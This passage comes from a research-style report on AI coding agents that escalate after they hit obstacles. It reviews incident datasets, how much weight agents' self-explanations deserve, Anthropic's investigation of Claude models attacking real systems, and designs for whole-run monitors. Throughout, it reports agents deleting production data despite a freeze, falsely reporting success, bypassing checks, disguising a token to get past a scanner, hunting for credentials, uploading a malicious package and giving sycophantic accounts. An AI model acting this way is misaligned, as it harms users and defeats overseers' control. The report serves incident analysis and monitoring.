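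This is a serious failure, but probably not escalation. The second change repeated the first and went no further, and the published excerpt describes no obstacle before the original deletion. The episode also shows that incident labels can be unreliable. Tang and colleagues classify it as a violation of an explicit constraint, but they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint after seeing the data loss.

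### Retrying that ends in a stall

A benchmark comes closer than a collection of incidents to showing what happens when agents get stuck, because researchers keep every run, including the uneventful ones. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three fairly small open models in six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks. The agents solved the task in 700 of the 1,800 runs. In 386 of the 1,100 failures (35.1%), the agent stalled, kept repeating actions that did not help, or used up its budget before finishing a repair. This was the largest group of failures, slightly ahead of the 362 in which the agent submitted a wrong or incomplete fix.

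These runs suggest that much retrying does no harm, and that an agent may just keep failing until it runs out of budget. Such cases barely appear in the GitHub collection, where only two of 547 issues have the label for an agent trapped in a loop. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found loops in about one in 20 sessions at Meta. Al Hasan and Biswas were looking for safety failures, so they had good reason to leave out harmless stalls, but anyone who reads only their collection will overestimate the danger of retrying.

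However, the benchmark cannot show that all 386 runs were harmless. Zhao and colleagues sorted failures by how the repair went wrong and had no category for side effects. Their reviewers gave each failure the first label that fitted from an ordered list. Stalls came before the category that includes tampering with tests, so a run in which the agent changed a test and then got stuck would count as a stall. The agents also worked in isolated environments on copies of public projects, which had no customer records to delete.

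A budget limit may also have stopped some agents before they tried anything drastic. The label covers any unfinished run that reached its limit, so it may also include agents that were making slow but sensible progress. Two Claude models labelled the 1,100 failures and agreed on 784 of them (kappa = 0.600). One of the models then settled the other 316 in a fresh session.

The share of failures that were stalls also varied widely. For the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, it was 95% in one harness and 3% in another. A different model stalled in only 25% of its failures in the first harness. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a third of any agent's failures will be stalls. The largest model tested had 80 billion parameters, and leading commercial models might behave differently.

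### A security vendor's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, May 2026) presents Cyera's count of 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organization without an outside attacker. Cyera sells software that protects companies' data, including from their own AI agents. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records from sources such as the AI Incident Database, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. They do not report how often the reviewers agreed with the model or with each other.

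The published breakdown lists 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data, and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which is 30 more than the total. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so.

Some of the cases also need checking. The entry on PocketOS says the company permanently lost some recent data, although Crane had announced a month earlier that Railway had recovered it. In another case, a publicly accessible database exposed customer records from a Sears chatbot, which sounds like a storage configuration mistake rather than something an agent did. The collection also counts three incidents in which agents stuck in loops ran up bills of exactly $47,000. These may be different events, but the identical sums suggest that one story may have been counted three times.

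Access control is the category most relevant to escalation. It includes agents that ran into a problem during a task and then did something they were not allowed to do. But it also includes systems that people deployed with no access limits, and there is no separate figure for each.

Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent whose retry loop cost $4,200 in three hours because nothing stopped it. An agent like that may never go beyond its original task or delete anything, but each attempt costs money. Stalling is harmless only when a run has a budget limit, as every run in the benchmark did.

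Halamish and Tokarev believe that most incidents never become public, because companies keep them quiet or fail to notice them. That is plausible, but their company sells protection and benefits if customers believe it. Their collection is best used as a list of leads, and a reviewer should check the original account of an incident before relying on it.

### Rising counts and falling rates

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. In the GitHub collection, the number of labels roughly doubled between June and July 2025 and then stayed high. These increases don't by themselves show that agents are becoming more dangerous.

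In session logs, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found fewer and fewer episodes per message from the developer between February 2025 and April 2026. The most likely explanation is that many more people were using agents, and giving them more to do, so the total number of failures could grow even as the typical session improved. Public attention may also have added to the increase, since people are more likely to report a type of incident they have read about.

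Broken constraints and false reports of success also made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Because the overall rate of episodes fell, these failures may not have become more common, but the shift suggests that agents improved faster at writing code than at obeying instructions or describing their work honestly.

Comparing products is even less reliable than comparing months. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the incidents they collected cluster in a few projects, such as Claude Code, and attribute this to the popularity of those tools and the activity on their issue trackers. Without knowing how many people used each tool, nobody can tell whether many complaints reflect an error-prone agent or a large number of users.

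### What a rate would require

To find out how often agents escalate after a failure, researchers would need to calculate:

escalation rate = runs in which the agent escalated after an obstacle ÷ runs in which the agent met an obstacle

Each collection lacks at least one of these numbers.

| Collection | Runs or sessions covered | Obstacles | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Unknown | Only if the user mentioned one | As users described it |
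| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | Not counted | Only if the developer objected |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,800 runs | Not counted, though stalls suggest them | Not counted |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Unknown | Not counted separately | As public accounts described it |

Combining the studies would not fill the gaps. For example, dividing the number of GitHub complaints by the number of benchmark failures would give a meaningless result, because the two counts come from different models, tasks and users.

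The GitHub reports also rarely include a full trajectory, which makes it hard to tell whether an action was a response to an error. For 15 of their issues, Al Hasan and Biswas tried to judge whether the model or the harness was at fault. They attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, but called the result preliminary because public reports seldom show what happened inside the agent.

Incident reports sometimes attribute damage to an agent that another program caused. One developer reported on GitHub that Claude Code kept wiping out unsaved changes to a project. The developer later found that the cause was a home-made tool running on the same machine, which regularly reset the folder to match an online copy. The original report described the damage accurately but named the wrong program, so annotators who had only that report could all have agreed on the wrong label.

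A company with complete logs of its own agents can estimate the rate better than any of these studies can. It can take a random sample of runs that contain an error or a refusal, read what the agent did next, and apply the four-part test to each. The sample has to be large, because a small one can easily miss a rare event. If a reviewer reads 300 such runs and finds no escalation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the company has 1,000 such runs a week, that could mean up to about ten escalations a week.

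## Weighing the accounts given afterwards

Most of what the public knows about the Replit deletion comes from explanations given afterwards. Explanations of an incident like this usually come from the agent, its user, the vendor that sells the agent and the developer that trained the model, each of whom could see a different part of what happened. The agent's account gets the most attention because it often reads like a confession, but it is the hardest to use as evidence.

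### How an agent comes to confess

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes its answer from the history of the run. The history usually contains the agent's commands and their results, so the agent can often list correctly what it did. But the history does not record why the model chose one command over another, apart from any reasoning the model wrote down at the time. The model therefore writes its explanation of motive afterwards, usually in response to a question that already accuses it of doing something wrong.

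The history can also have gaps, because in a long run the harness replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that each compaction can leave out details about why a fix failed. An agent that has lost those details can still write a fluent account of the failure.

An agent's answers may lean towards what the questioner seems to want, even though the agent has no money or job to lose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the reasons to doubt those explanations, along with hallucination and bias.

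Replit's agent made its best-known confession "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware. The confession contains several claims, and a reviewer has to check each one in a different way.

| Claim by Replit's agent | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It ran database commands without permission | Compare the command log with the written freeze | The freeze is documented, but the log is unpublished |
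| It destroyed all production data | Compare the database before and after | Replit's chief executive confirmed a deletion, and the data came back |
| A rollback was impossible | Read the product's documentation, then try a rollback | False |
| It "panicked" | No log could show this | Untestable |

The agent may have described the commands correctly but made up the claim that it panicked. A reviewer can record that the agent gave panic as its reason, but should leave panic out of any finding about the cause.

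The rollback claim made the agent look worse than it was. A language model can invent a damaging detail as easily as a flattering one, so its admissions don't merit the extra trust people tend to give a witness who admits something damaging, which few people would make up. Fortune reports that Lemkin, the customer, suspected the agent had either fabricated the answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, the agent's self-criticism was not evidence that its account was reliable.

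### Changing the question changes the answer

The best evidence on how agents answer such questions comes from a much more serious set of incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Because Anthropic had the full transcripts, its researchers could stop a transcript at any point, insert a question and collect many answers.

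One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The first answer alone would suggest an honest misunderstanding, while the second alone would look like a confession.

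The answers from Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, also varied with who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The rate was near zero after the first compaction in its run and rose to about 40% after the second.

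Models will also admit to biased reasoning that was not theirs. The researchers gave the transcripts to other models, as if each were continuing its own run, and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 said yes nearly every time. Mythos 5 said yes only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript. Anthropic found the newer models' frankness reassuring, and their answers were a fair reading of the text. But neither model could remember a motive, because neither had taken the actions.

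A screenshot of an agent's confession shows only one of the answers it might have given. If the vendor has kept the conversation, a reviewer can ask the vendor to rerun the question several times with neutral wording. Consistent answers may still be wrong, but if the answers vary widely, none of them should be treated as strong evidence.

### Do explanations match behaviour?

The case for taking models' explanations seriously is stronger than these examples suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation, one that reflects what drove a decision, should help an observer predict the model's next decision. They tested 18 models on questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. A second model then predicted, with and without the explanation, how the first would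 answer for a case that differed in no more than two details.

They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 points out of 20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, with five models taking turns as observer, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

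In the same experiment, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the vehicle into the men.

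These results apply only partly to incidents, because the models in the study made one yes-or-no judgement and explained it immediately, whereas Replit's agent was explaining a long run to an angry customer. The study gives reviewers good reason to look for leads in an agent's explanation, but not to treat the stated motive as a finding.

A convincing explanation isn't necessarily faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input in a way that would change their own decision. Larger models did this better. Guiding models with a rationale in the prompt made their edits look more like a human's choices but less faithful to the model's own. Greater size may also stop helping at some point, since Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models.

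Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is usually better evidence than a later confession, because nobody had yet accused it of anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent that openly planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat by skipping tests. The paper also cites evidence that penalizing such reasoning during training can teach models to hide the behaviour. A transcript that doesn't state a bad intention is therefore weaker evidence than one that does.

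### Testing a stated reason

A reviewer who can rerun the model can test the reasons it gives. If a stated reason drove the behaviour, removing that reason should change what the model does.

Opus 4.7's account mostly passed this test. The model had treated the company as real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. In replays of the unedited transcript, it acted on the company's system about 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system refusing access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's careless belief that it had permission seems to have mattered.

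Mythos 5's account held up much worse. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In replays, the researchers inserted evidence that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

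The same method works on ordinary coding tasks. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an agent running on the model Kimi K2 Thinking that had to add an automatic code check to a project and then save its work. Existing errors made the check fail, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the agent disobeyed its instructions by bypassing the check. In its reasoning, it often complained about how much work the errors would take to fix. The workarounds became less common when the investigators reduced the number of errors, so the complaint probably reflected the cause. They found no sign that the agent then tried to steer reviewers away from the workaround, though they warn that their test could have missed this.

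Another case in the essay, which looked like deliberate deception, had a simpler explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and disobeyed when that tool was broken. It stopped disobeying once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. A reviewer should check for a gap like this in the instructions before attributing a motive to the agent.

### Obstacles missing from the final message

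Agents also give unprompted accounts in the message that closes a task. Trehan and Chopra's agents, for example, often reported success after an experiment had clearly failed. A closing message can also mislead by leaving out an obstacle.

To show that an agent escalated, a reviewer must first establish what obstacle it met. If the agent met a permission error and reports only its workaround, the workaround looks like a free choice. A reviewer should search the tool results for errors and refusals before reading the closing message, then note which of them the message omits.

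### What users can and cannot see

The user knows what they asked for and what they found afterwards, but they may not have watched the agent's commands and may have been away when the damage happened. They also have reasons to blame the agent, since doing so can help them get a refund and draws attention away from the access they granted or the backups they didn't make.

Users can pass on an agent's errors in good faith, but Lemkin publicly corrected the false rollback claim, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, even though the correction made his loss look smaller. That makes him more credible on other points he could see for himself, but when he repeats the agent's explanation, he is still not speaking from first-hand knowledge.

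Corrections don't always reach the records that reviewers consult. The AI-generated text of *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had posted a day before the entry's date that the rollback had worked. It also claims that the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion, but the dated posts don't support that sequence.

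To check a user's account, a reviewer needs the original prompts with their times, the permissions the user gave the agent, and a history of changes to the files or database. These records can also show that another program did the damage, as in the case of the developer who blamed Claude Code for deletions by a home-made tool.

### What the vendor knows

The vendor usually has the best view of what happened because it runs the harness, where it can see which commands the agent issued, and sometimes the affected database too. But it also has an interest in presenting the incident as a user's misunderstanding, a fault in someone else's model, or a problem it has already fixed.

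The Replit case produced more than one of these accounts. Masad, the company's chief executive, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible", which puts the fault in the product. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article giving Masad's side, which said the deletion "was not a catastrophic software failure" and stressed that users might overestimate what coding agents can do. Both accounts may be partly true, but the emphasis on users' expectations would need support from what Replit had told customers about its databases before the deletion.

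A vendor can support its account by releasing a timestamped list of commands, the database log, and snapshots from before and after the loss. If it only describes new safeguards, reviewers learn what it changed but not necessarily what went wrong.

### The model developer's revised account

The model's developer can examine things nobody else can, including how it trained the model and what happens inside the model when it runs. But it may not have the user's files or the vendor's logs. It also has a reputation to protect, and a configuration mistake is easier to fix and to explain to customers than a model that behaves badly.

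Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July as its current understanding of its security incidents. The post treated them as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when describing their beliefs.

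The later version is more credible, partly because it is less flattering. Anthropic also disclosed something only the developer could have revealed, that it had removed from Mythos 5's training some exercises that teach models to respect limits, and it now thinks that was a mistake. But a severe reading of the incidents is also somewhat useful to the company, since it cites them in the post to support its policy of pacing AI development. A reviewer should therefore weigh the experiments and not rely on how candid the post sounds.

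### What the full transcripts added

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some runs that had internet access. A later scan of those runs found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further incident of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

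Unlike the Replit screenshots, the transcripts show the obstacle each of the three agents met before it went beyond the exercise and caused harm. Opus 4.7 had taken around 1,800 actions without finding the answer on its proper target. An unreleased research model lost access to its target when the machine shut down on schedule. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

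The researchers also tested whether the lack of a way out contributed, by replaying the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without a penalty. Every time, it quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is much better evidence of a link between the obstacle and the response than any explanation an agent could produce afterwards.

On recklessness, Anthropic concluded that the models kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. The research model eventually recognized that a company was real and stopped, but in replays from that moment it stopped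 within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A reader could not have known this from the original transcript alone.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. A transcript supports the claim about hiding evidence fairly well, because deleting a log would itself appear as an action. It is weaker evidence that the models were honest about what they believed. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers under questioning, and tools for reading a model's internal activity picked up hints of doubts it had not expressed, though Anthropic calls those hints inconclusive. Anthropic's finding also shouldn't be applied to agents in general. A May 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents at four companies, and The Decoder writes that they included attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

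Even complete logs did not prevent factual mistakes. Within days, Anthropic corrected its post to say that the research model had gained access to one neighbouring system, not several, and that the malicious package had stayed online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes.

### What an outsider cannot check

Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the order of events in the most serious case. They can't rerun the unreleased research model, inspect the training data or repeat the search of 481 million transcripts. They also can't easily check the AI graders that sorted most of the models' answers. Anthropic's staff couldn't check every label by hand, and they advise more caution with individual rates than with comparisons between conditions. They also studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others.

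Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. How much such a review can establish depends on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

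OpenAI let outside investigators look more closely after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, Greenblatt's employer, reports that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, mostly from one week. The investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's own report on the incident. Readers who see the word "independent" should therefore find out which records the investigators received, who chose them and who could remove findings.

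### The minimum record

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for investigators, even if the published report has to leave out private material. A reviewer should ask for these logs immediately, because companies may not keep them for long. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

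The evidence should also be copied before any attempt at recovery. According to the guide quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback reversed the agent's conversation along with the database, so the rollback that recovered Lemkin's data could also have removed part of the record.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum needed to replay an incident. To judge whether the agent escalated, a reviewer also needs records of its instructions and access.

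| Record to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The request and all standing instructions, in their original wording | What the task included and which limits applied |
| The full trajectory with times, including stated reasoning, exact error messages and any compactions | Whether an obstacle came first and how the agent responded |
| Logs from the harness and the affected system, stored where the agent cannot change them | Whether the commands ran and what they did |
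| The versions and settings of the model, harness and tools | Whether someone else can replay the run |
| Every permission and credential the agent used, and how it got them | Whether it extended its reach |
| Copies of the files and data from before and after the harm | What changed |
| Each recovery attempt and its result | How much of the loss was permanent |
| Later statements, with their authors, dates and the exact questions asked | Which claims depend on memory, interest or a leading question |

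If any of these is missing, the report should name the gap and whoever last held the record.

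## Designing a monitor that reads the whole run

While the agent is working, the harness already has most of the records a reviewer would need after an incident, including the user's request, every command and every error message. A trajectory monitor could therefore apply much of the four-part test before any harm happens. It has to detect in time that an agent that keeps failing has begun to take bigger risks, but it doesn't have to prove escalation.

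### Why single actions look harmless

Many safety checks evaluate each action separately. Such a check can block a command that deletes a database, but the steps before the deletion often look like ordinary work, such as reading settings files, logging in to servers and rerunning scripts. Reading a settings file deserves more attention when it comes straight after three permission errors, and a check that receives only the file's name can't account for those errors.

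*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads the customers' emails, saves notes and sends a message. Each step follows from the request, but if the message contains the customers' raw data, the steps together amount to a leak.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the problem in real use. OpenAI staff were trying out a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped at a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one run, a scanner blocked the model's action because it contained a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and openly wrote that this was the purpose. The second attempt looked clean to a scanner that judged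 each action separately. A monitor with a record of the first block would have had good reason to check the next attempt more closely. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory.

### Six signals of escalation

A monitor can look for escalation by comparing each action with what came before it. The harness can compute most of the useful signals without a language model.

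The first is the number of failures since the agent last made progress. To count them, the harness has to record each action and its outcome. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, did this for 9,374 runs of coding agents, using fixed text-matching rules to tell a clean edit from one that caused a syntax error, and a passing test from a failing one. A monitor can add one to the count after each failure and reset it when, for example, a test passes for the first time. Finding a password should not reset the count, even though the agent may treat it as a breakthrough.

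The length of the run is a poor substitute for this count. All 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied took longer on average when they failed than when they succeeded, but when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps (44.0 on average, against 39.6). Hard tasks take longer, so a monitor that flagged long runs would keep interrupting agents that were working carefully on hard problems.

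Repeated calls are another sign that an agent is stuck. The harness can strip out details that change every time, such as timestamps, and compare the tool and its inputs with the last few calls. Nanda and colleagues look for three similar calls in a row, while *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses five consecutive steps in the same state. On one set of coding runs in that paper, a cycling threshold strict enough to give no false alarms caught only 11.3% of failures. Most stalls are harmless, so repetition is better evidence that an agent is stuck than that it is dangerous.

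To detect widening reach and falling reversibility, a monitor needs a scale for each. Dhodapkar and Pishori rank an agent's tools from reading, through writing files and running code, to using the network, and record the highest level the agent has used so far. An action above that level is a warning sign, particularly after failures. They grade reversibility as full, partial or none, but their formula keeps only the grade of the latest action. A harmless read after a permanent deletion would make the run look reversible again, so it is safer to keep the worst grade so far. Their tool ranking also gives every command-line call the same risk. It would be better to rate each command by what it can affect.

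The harness can keep a list of the credentials issued for the task and check the login or token in each command against it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. A search like that justifies a warning, or a stop if the agent uses any token it finds.

The hardest signal to compute is whether an action conflicts with a standing constraint, because someone has to interpret the constraint. A database freeze can be translated fairly easily into a ban on commands that write to the database's address. An instruction like "Be careful with customer data" is harder to turn into a rule, so a language model would have to compare each action with the original wording. The monitor also needs its own copy of that wording, because OpenAI found that its models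 got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and compaction may remove the instructions from the agent's history.

All of this depends on a complete log. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their instructions on harmless tasks, requires its test harness to log every route an agent could use to exceed them, because a verdict can't account for actions the observer missed. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script that deletes a folder, the command log shows only that it ran a script. *SNARE* (2026) addresses part of this problem by checking for files that appeared or disappeared without the user asking, which doesn't require a language model.

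### An illustrative rule

The rule below combines the six signals. Its thresholds are illustrative and would need testing on real runs.

```
fails = 0;  top_reach = 0;  top_undo = 0

for each action the agent proposes:
    repeats = near-identical calls in a row, counting this one
    stuck   = fails >= 2 or repeats >= 3

    if it uses a credential not issued for the task:  HOLD
    else if it conflicts with a standing constraint:  HOLD
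    else if stuck and undo(action) > top_undo:        HOLD
    else if stuck and reach(action) > top_reach:      WARN
    else:                                             ALLOW

    once the action has run:
        raise top_reach and top_undo if it exceeded them
        if it failed:         fails = fails + 1
        if it made progress:  fails = 0
```

HOLD makes the action wait for a person's approval, and WARN alerts the user while the run continues. Reach is 0 for reading project files, 1 for changing them or the test database, 2 for anything else on the developer's machine, and 3 for live systems and outside services. Undo is 0 if there is nothing to reverse, 1 if a saved copy exists, and 2 if there is no known way to reverse the action.

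Suppose a developer asks an agent to load new prices into a shop's test database and adds, "Change nothing that the live shop uses." The monitor's rule only records its verdicts, so it doesn't stop the agent.

| Step | Action and result | Failures before it | Reach | Undo | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the price list; works | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | Runs the import script; "permission denied" | 0 | 1 | 1 | Allow |
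| 3 | Runs it again; same error | 1 | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| 4 | Runs it with fewer rows at a time; same error | 2 | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| 5 | Searches the developer's home folder for logins; finds one for a backup tool | 3 | 2 | 0 | Warn |
| 6 | Logs in with it; reaches the live database | 3 | 3 | 0 | Hold |
| 7 | Deletes the price table so that the script can create a new one; works | 3 | 3 | 2 | Hold |
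| 8 | Runs the import script with the new login; works | 3 | 3 | 1 | Hold |

At step 2, reach and undo both rise, but the rule allows the action because nothing has failed yet. By step 4, the agent counts as stuck because it has failed twice and is making a third near-identical call. The rule still allows the call because it is no riskier than the earlier ones. The search at step 5 goes beyond anything the agent has done before, so it triggers the warning. The borrowed login triggers a hold at step 6, before the agent has changed anything in the live shop.

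A check on individual actions might well have stopped step 7, since deleting a table is plainly dangerous. The login at step 6 would have looked less suspicious, and at step 8 the agent runs the same script as at step 2.

The rule has gaps. If the monitor, like the agent, wrongly classifies the login as leading to the test database, it will rate the reach of steps 6 and 7 too low and miss the conflict with the developer's instruction, though the credential check would still work in this run. The rule gives no warning when an agent starts looking for logins after one error, and trivial progress resets the count. It would also hold a legitimate action if the developer had approved the backup login in conversation but nobody had added it to the list.

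### Wink at Meta

Wink is the most fully reported monitor of this kind in everyday use. Nanda and colleagues built it for a coding assistant that thousands of Meta's developers use. They studied hundreds of runs that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops. Tool call failures are repeated, uncorrected mistakes in using a tool, such as wrong inputs.

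Language models then classified a random sample of about 42,800 runs from five weeks of use. The engineers wanted at least 80% of each classifier's flags to be correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The classifiers flagged at least one problem in 12,499 runs, or 29.2%. Ignored instructions were the most common problem, at 15.95%, followed by tool call failures at 14.02%. These figures are rough because up to a fifth of the flags in a category could be wrong, and Nanda and colleagues do not report how many problems the classifiers missed.

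Agents running on a newer model still needed monitoring. Those on Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% of runs compared with 18.69%), but looped more often (3.59% compared with 2.18%).

In the live system, the monitor reads the run in the background at fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment). After each action, the harness checks for a finished verdict. If the monitor has found a problem, the harness adds advice, hidden from the developer, to the agent's conversation. For example, an agent that keeps reading an unchanged file gets advice to use the copy already in its history.

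Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. A language model judged whether the advice worked by reading each run up to the advice and for 15 steps after it. It marked the agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 4,723 of the 5,194 runs with a single intervention (90.9%) and in 4,238 of the 5,360 runs with several (79.1%).

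The 90.9% probably overstates how well Wink works. If the first piece of advice fails, the monitor will often step in again, which moves the run into the other group. Across both groups, the recovery rate is 84.9%. Some agents would also have recovered without help, as Nanda and colleagues noticed when advice arrived late. They checked the judge by hand on only "tens" of runs and found that about 86% of its recovery verdicts were right.

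The comparison with the other half of the traffic is better evidence, and the effects in that comparison are much smaller. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Measure | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
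| Running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

The change in running time could easily be due to chance. The other effects look real, and they are small partly because the averages include sessions in which Wink never intervened. In a separate experiment, the monitor found problems in 18.61% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.14% when it also gave advice. That difference is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the statistical test treated checks of the same run as independent.

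None of these measures covers deleted data, leaked secrets or other destructive harm, so the study can't show that Wink would prevent an incident. It does show a limit of relying on advice, because the agent had ignored the advice in 37% of the unrecovered runs the engineers examined. Advice about drifting from instructions also sometimes makes the agent stop and ask the user. Nanda and colleagues consider this a drawback, but it is often what the agent should do to prevent harm.

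### Blocking checks and asynchronous observers

Developers using Wink never wait for the monitor, but an agent can finish a dangerous command before the verdict arrives. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that advice from an observer like Wink arrives at unpredictable steps, depending on how fast the agent's and observer's models run. The paper presents a version that pauses the agent at each inspection. With an inspection every five steps, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 34% of 300 programming tasks, up from 17%.

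Wang and colleagues' own monitor, Cadence, can give the agent advice, or discard a proposed action before it runs and make the agent choose another. It raised the share of solved tasks to 42.3%. The share was 35% when Cadence could only give advice and 38% when it always discarded the action. Giving only advice also used about 12% more tokens than always discarding the action, partly because an agent that has deleted an important file needs extra steps to repair the damage. But these figures measure how often the agent completed a repair on a benchmark, not how often it caused harm. Stronger agents also gain less. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence raised the share only from 48.3% to 53%.

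Frequent inspection helped most when the agent was in trouble. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues took 155 tasks that an agent had failed on its own. The agent solved 23.9% of them when it was inspected every three steps and 14.2% when it was inspected every 15. Cadence therefore starts with an inspection every five steps and lengthens the gap, to at most 20, while the run seems to be going well. This saves money, but a single request can delete a database between inspections, so actions that can't be undone need a separate check.

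A blocking check can still take the whole run into account. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the system's state, works out how a proposed action would change it, and blocks the action if the result would break a policy. The monitor in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) also checks the run before each action. It uses fixed rules because a language model judge makes mistakes and adds its own unpredictability. Fixed rules also miss some failures. In 35 of 152 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a rule-based monitor never reacted because the agent had reasoned badly without behaving oddly. This is a smaller problem when monitoring for escalation, because a sudden attempt to access something new matters more than a poor repair.

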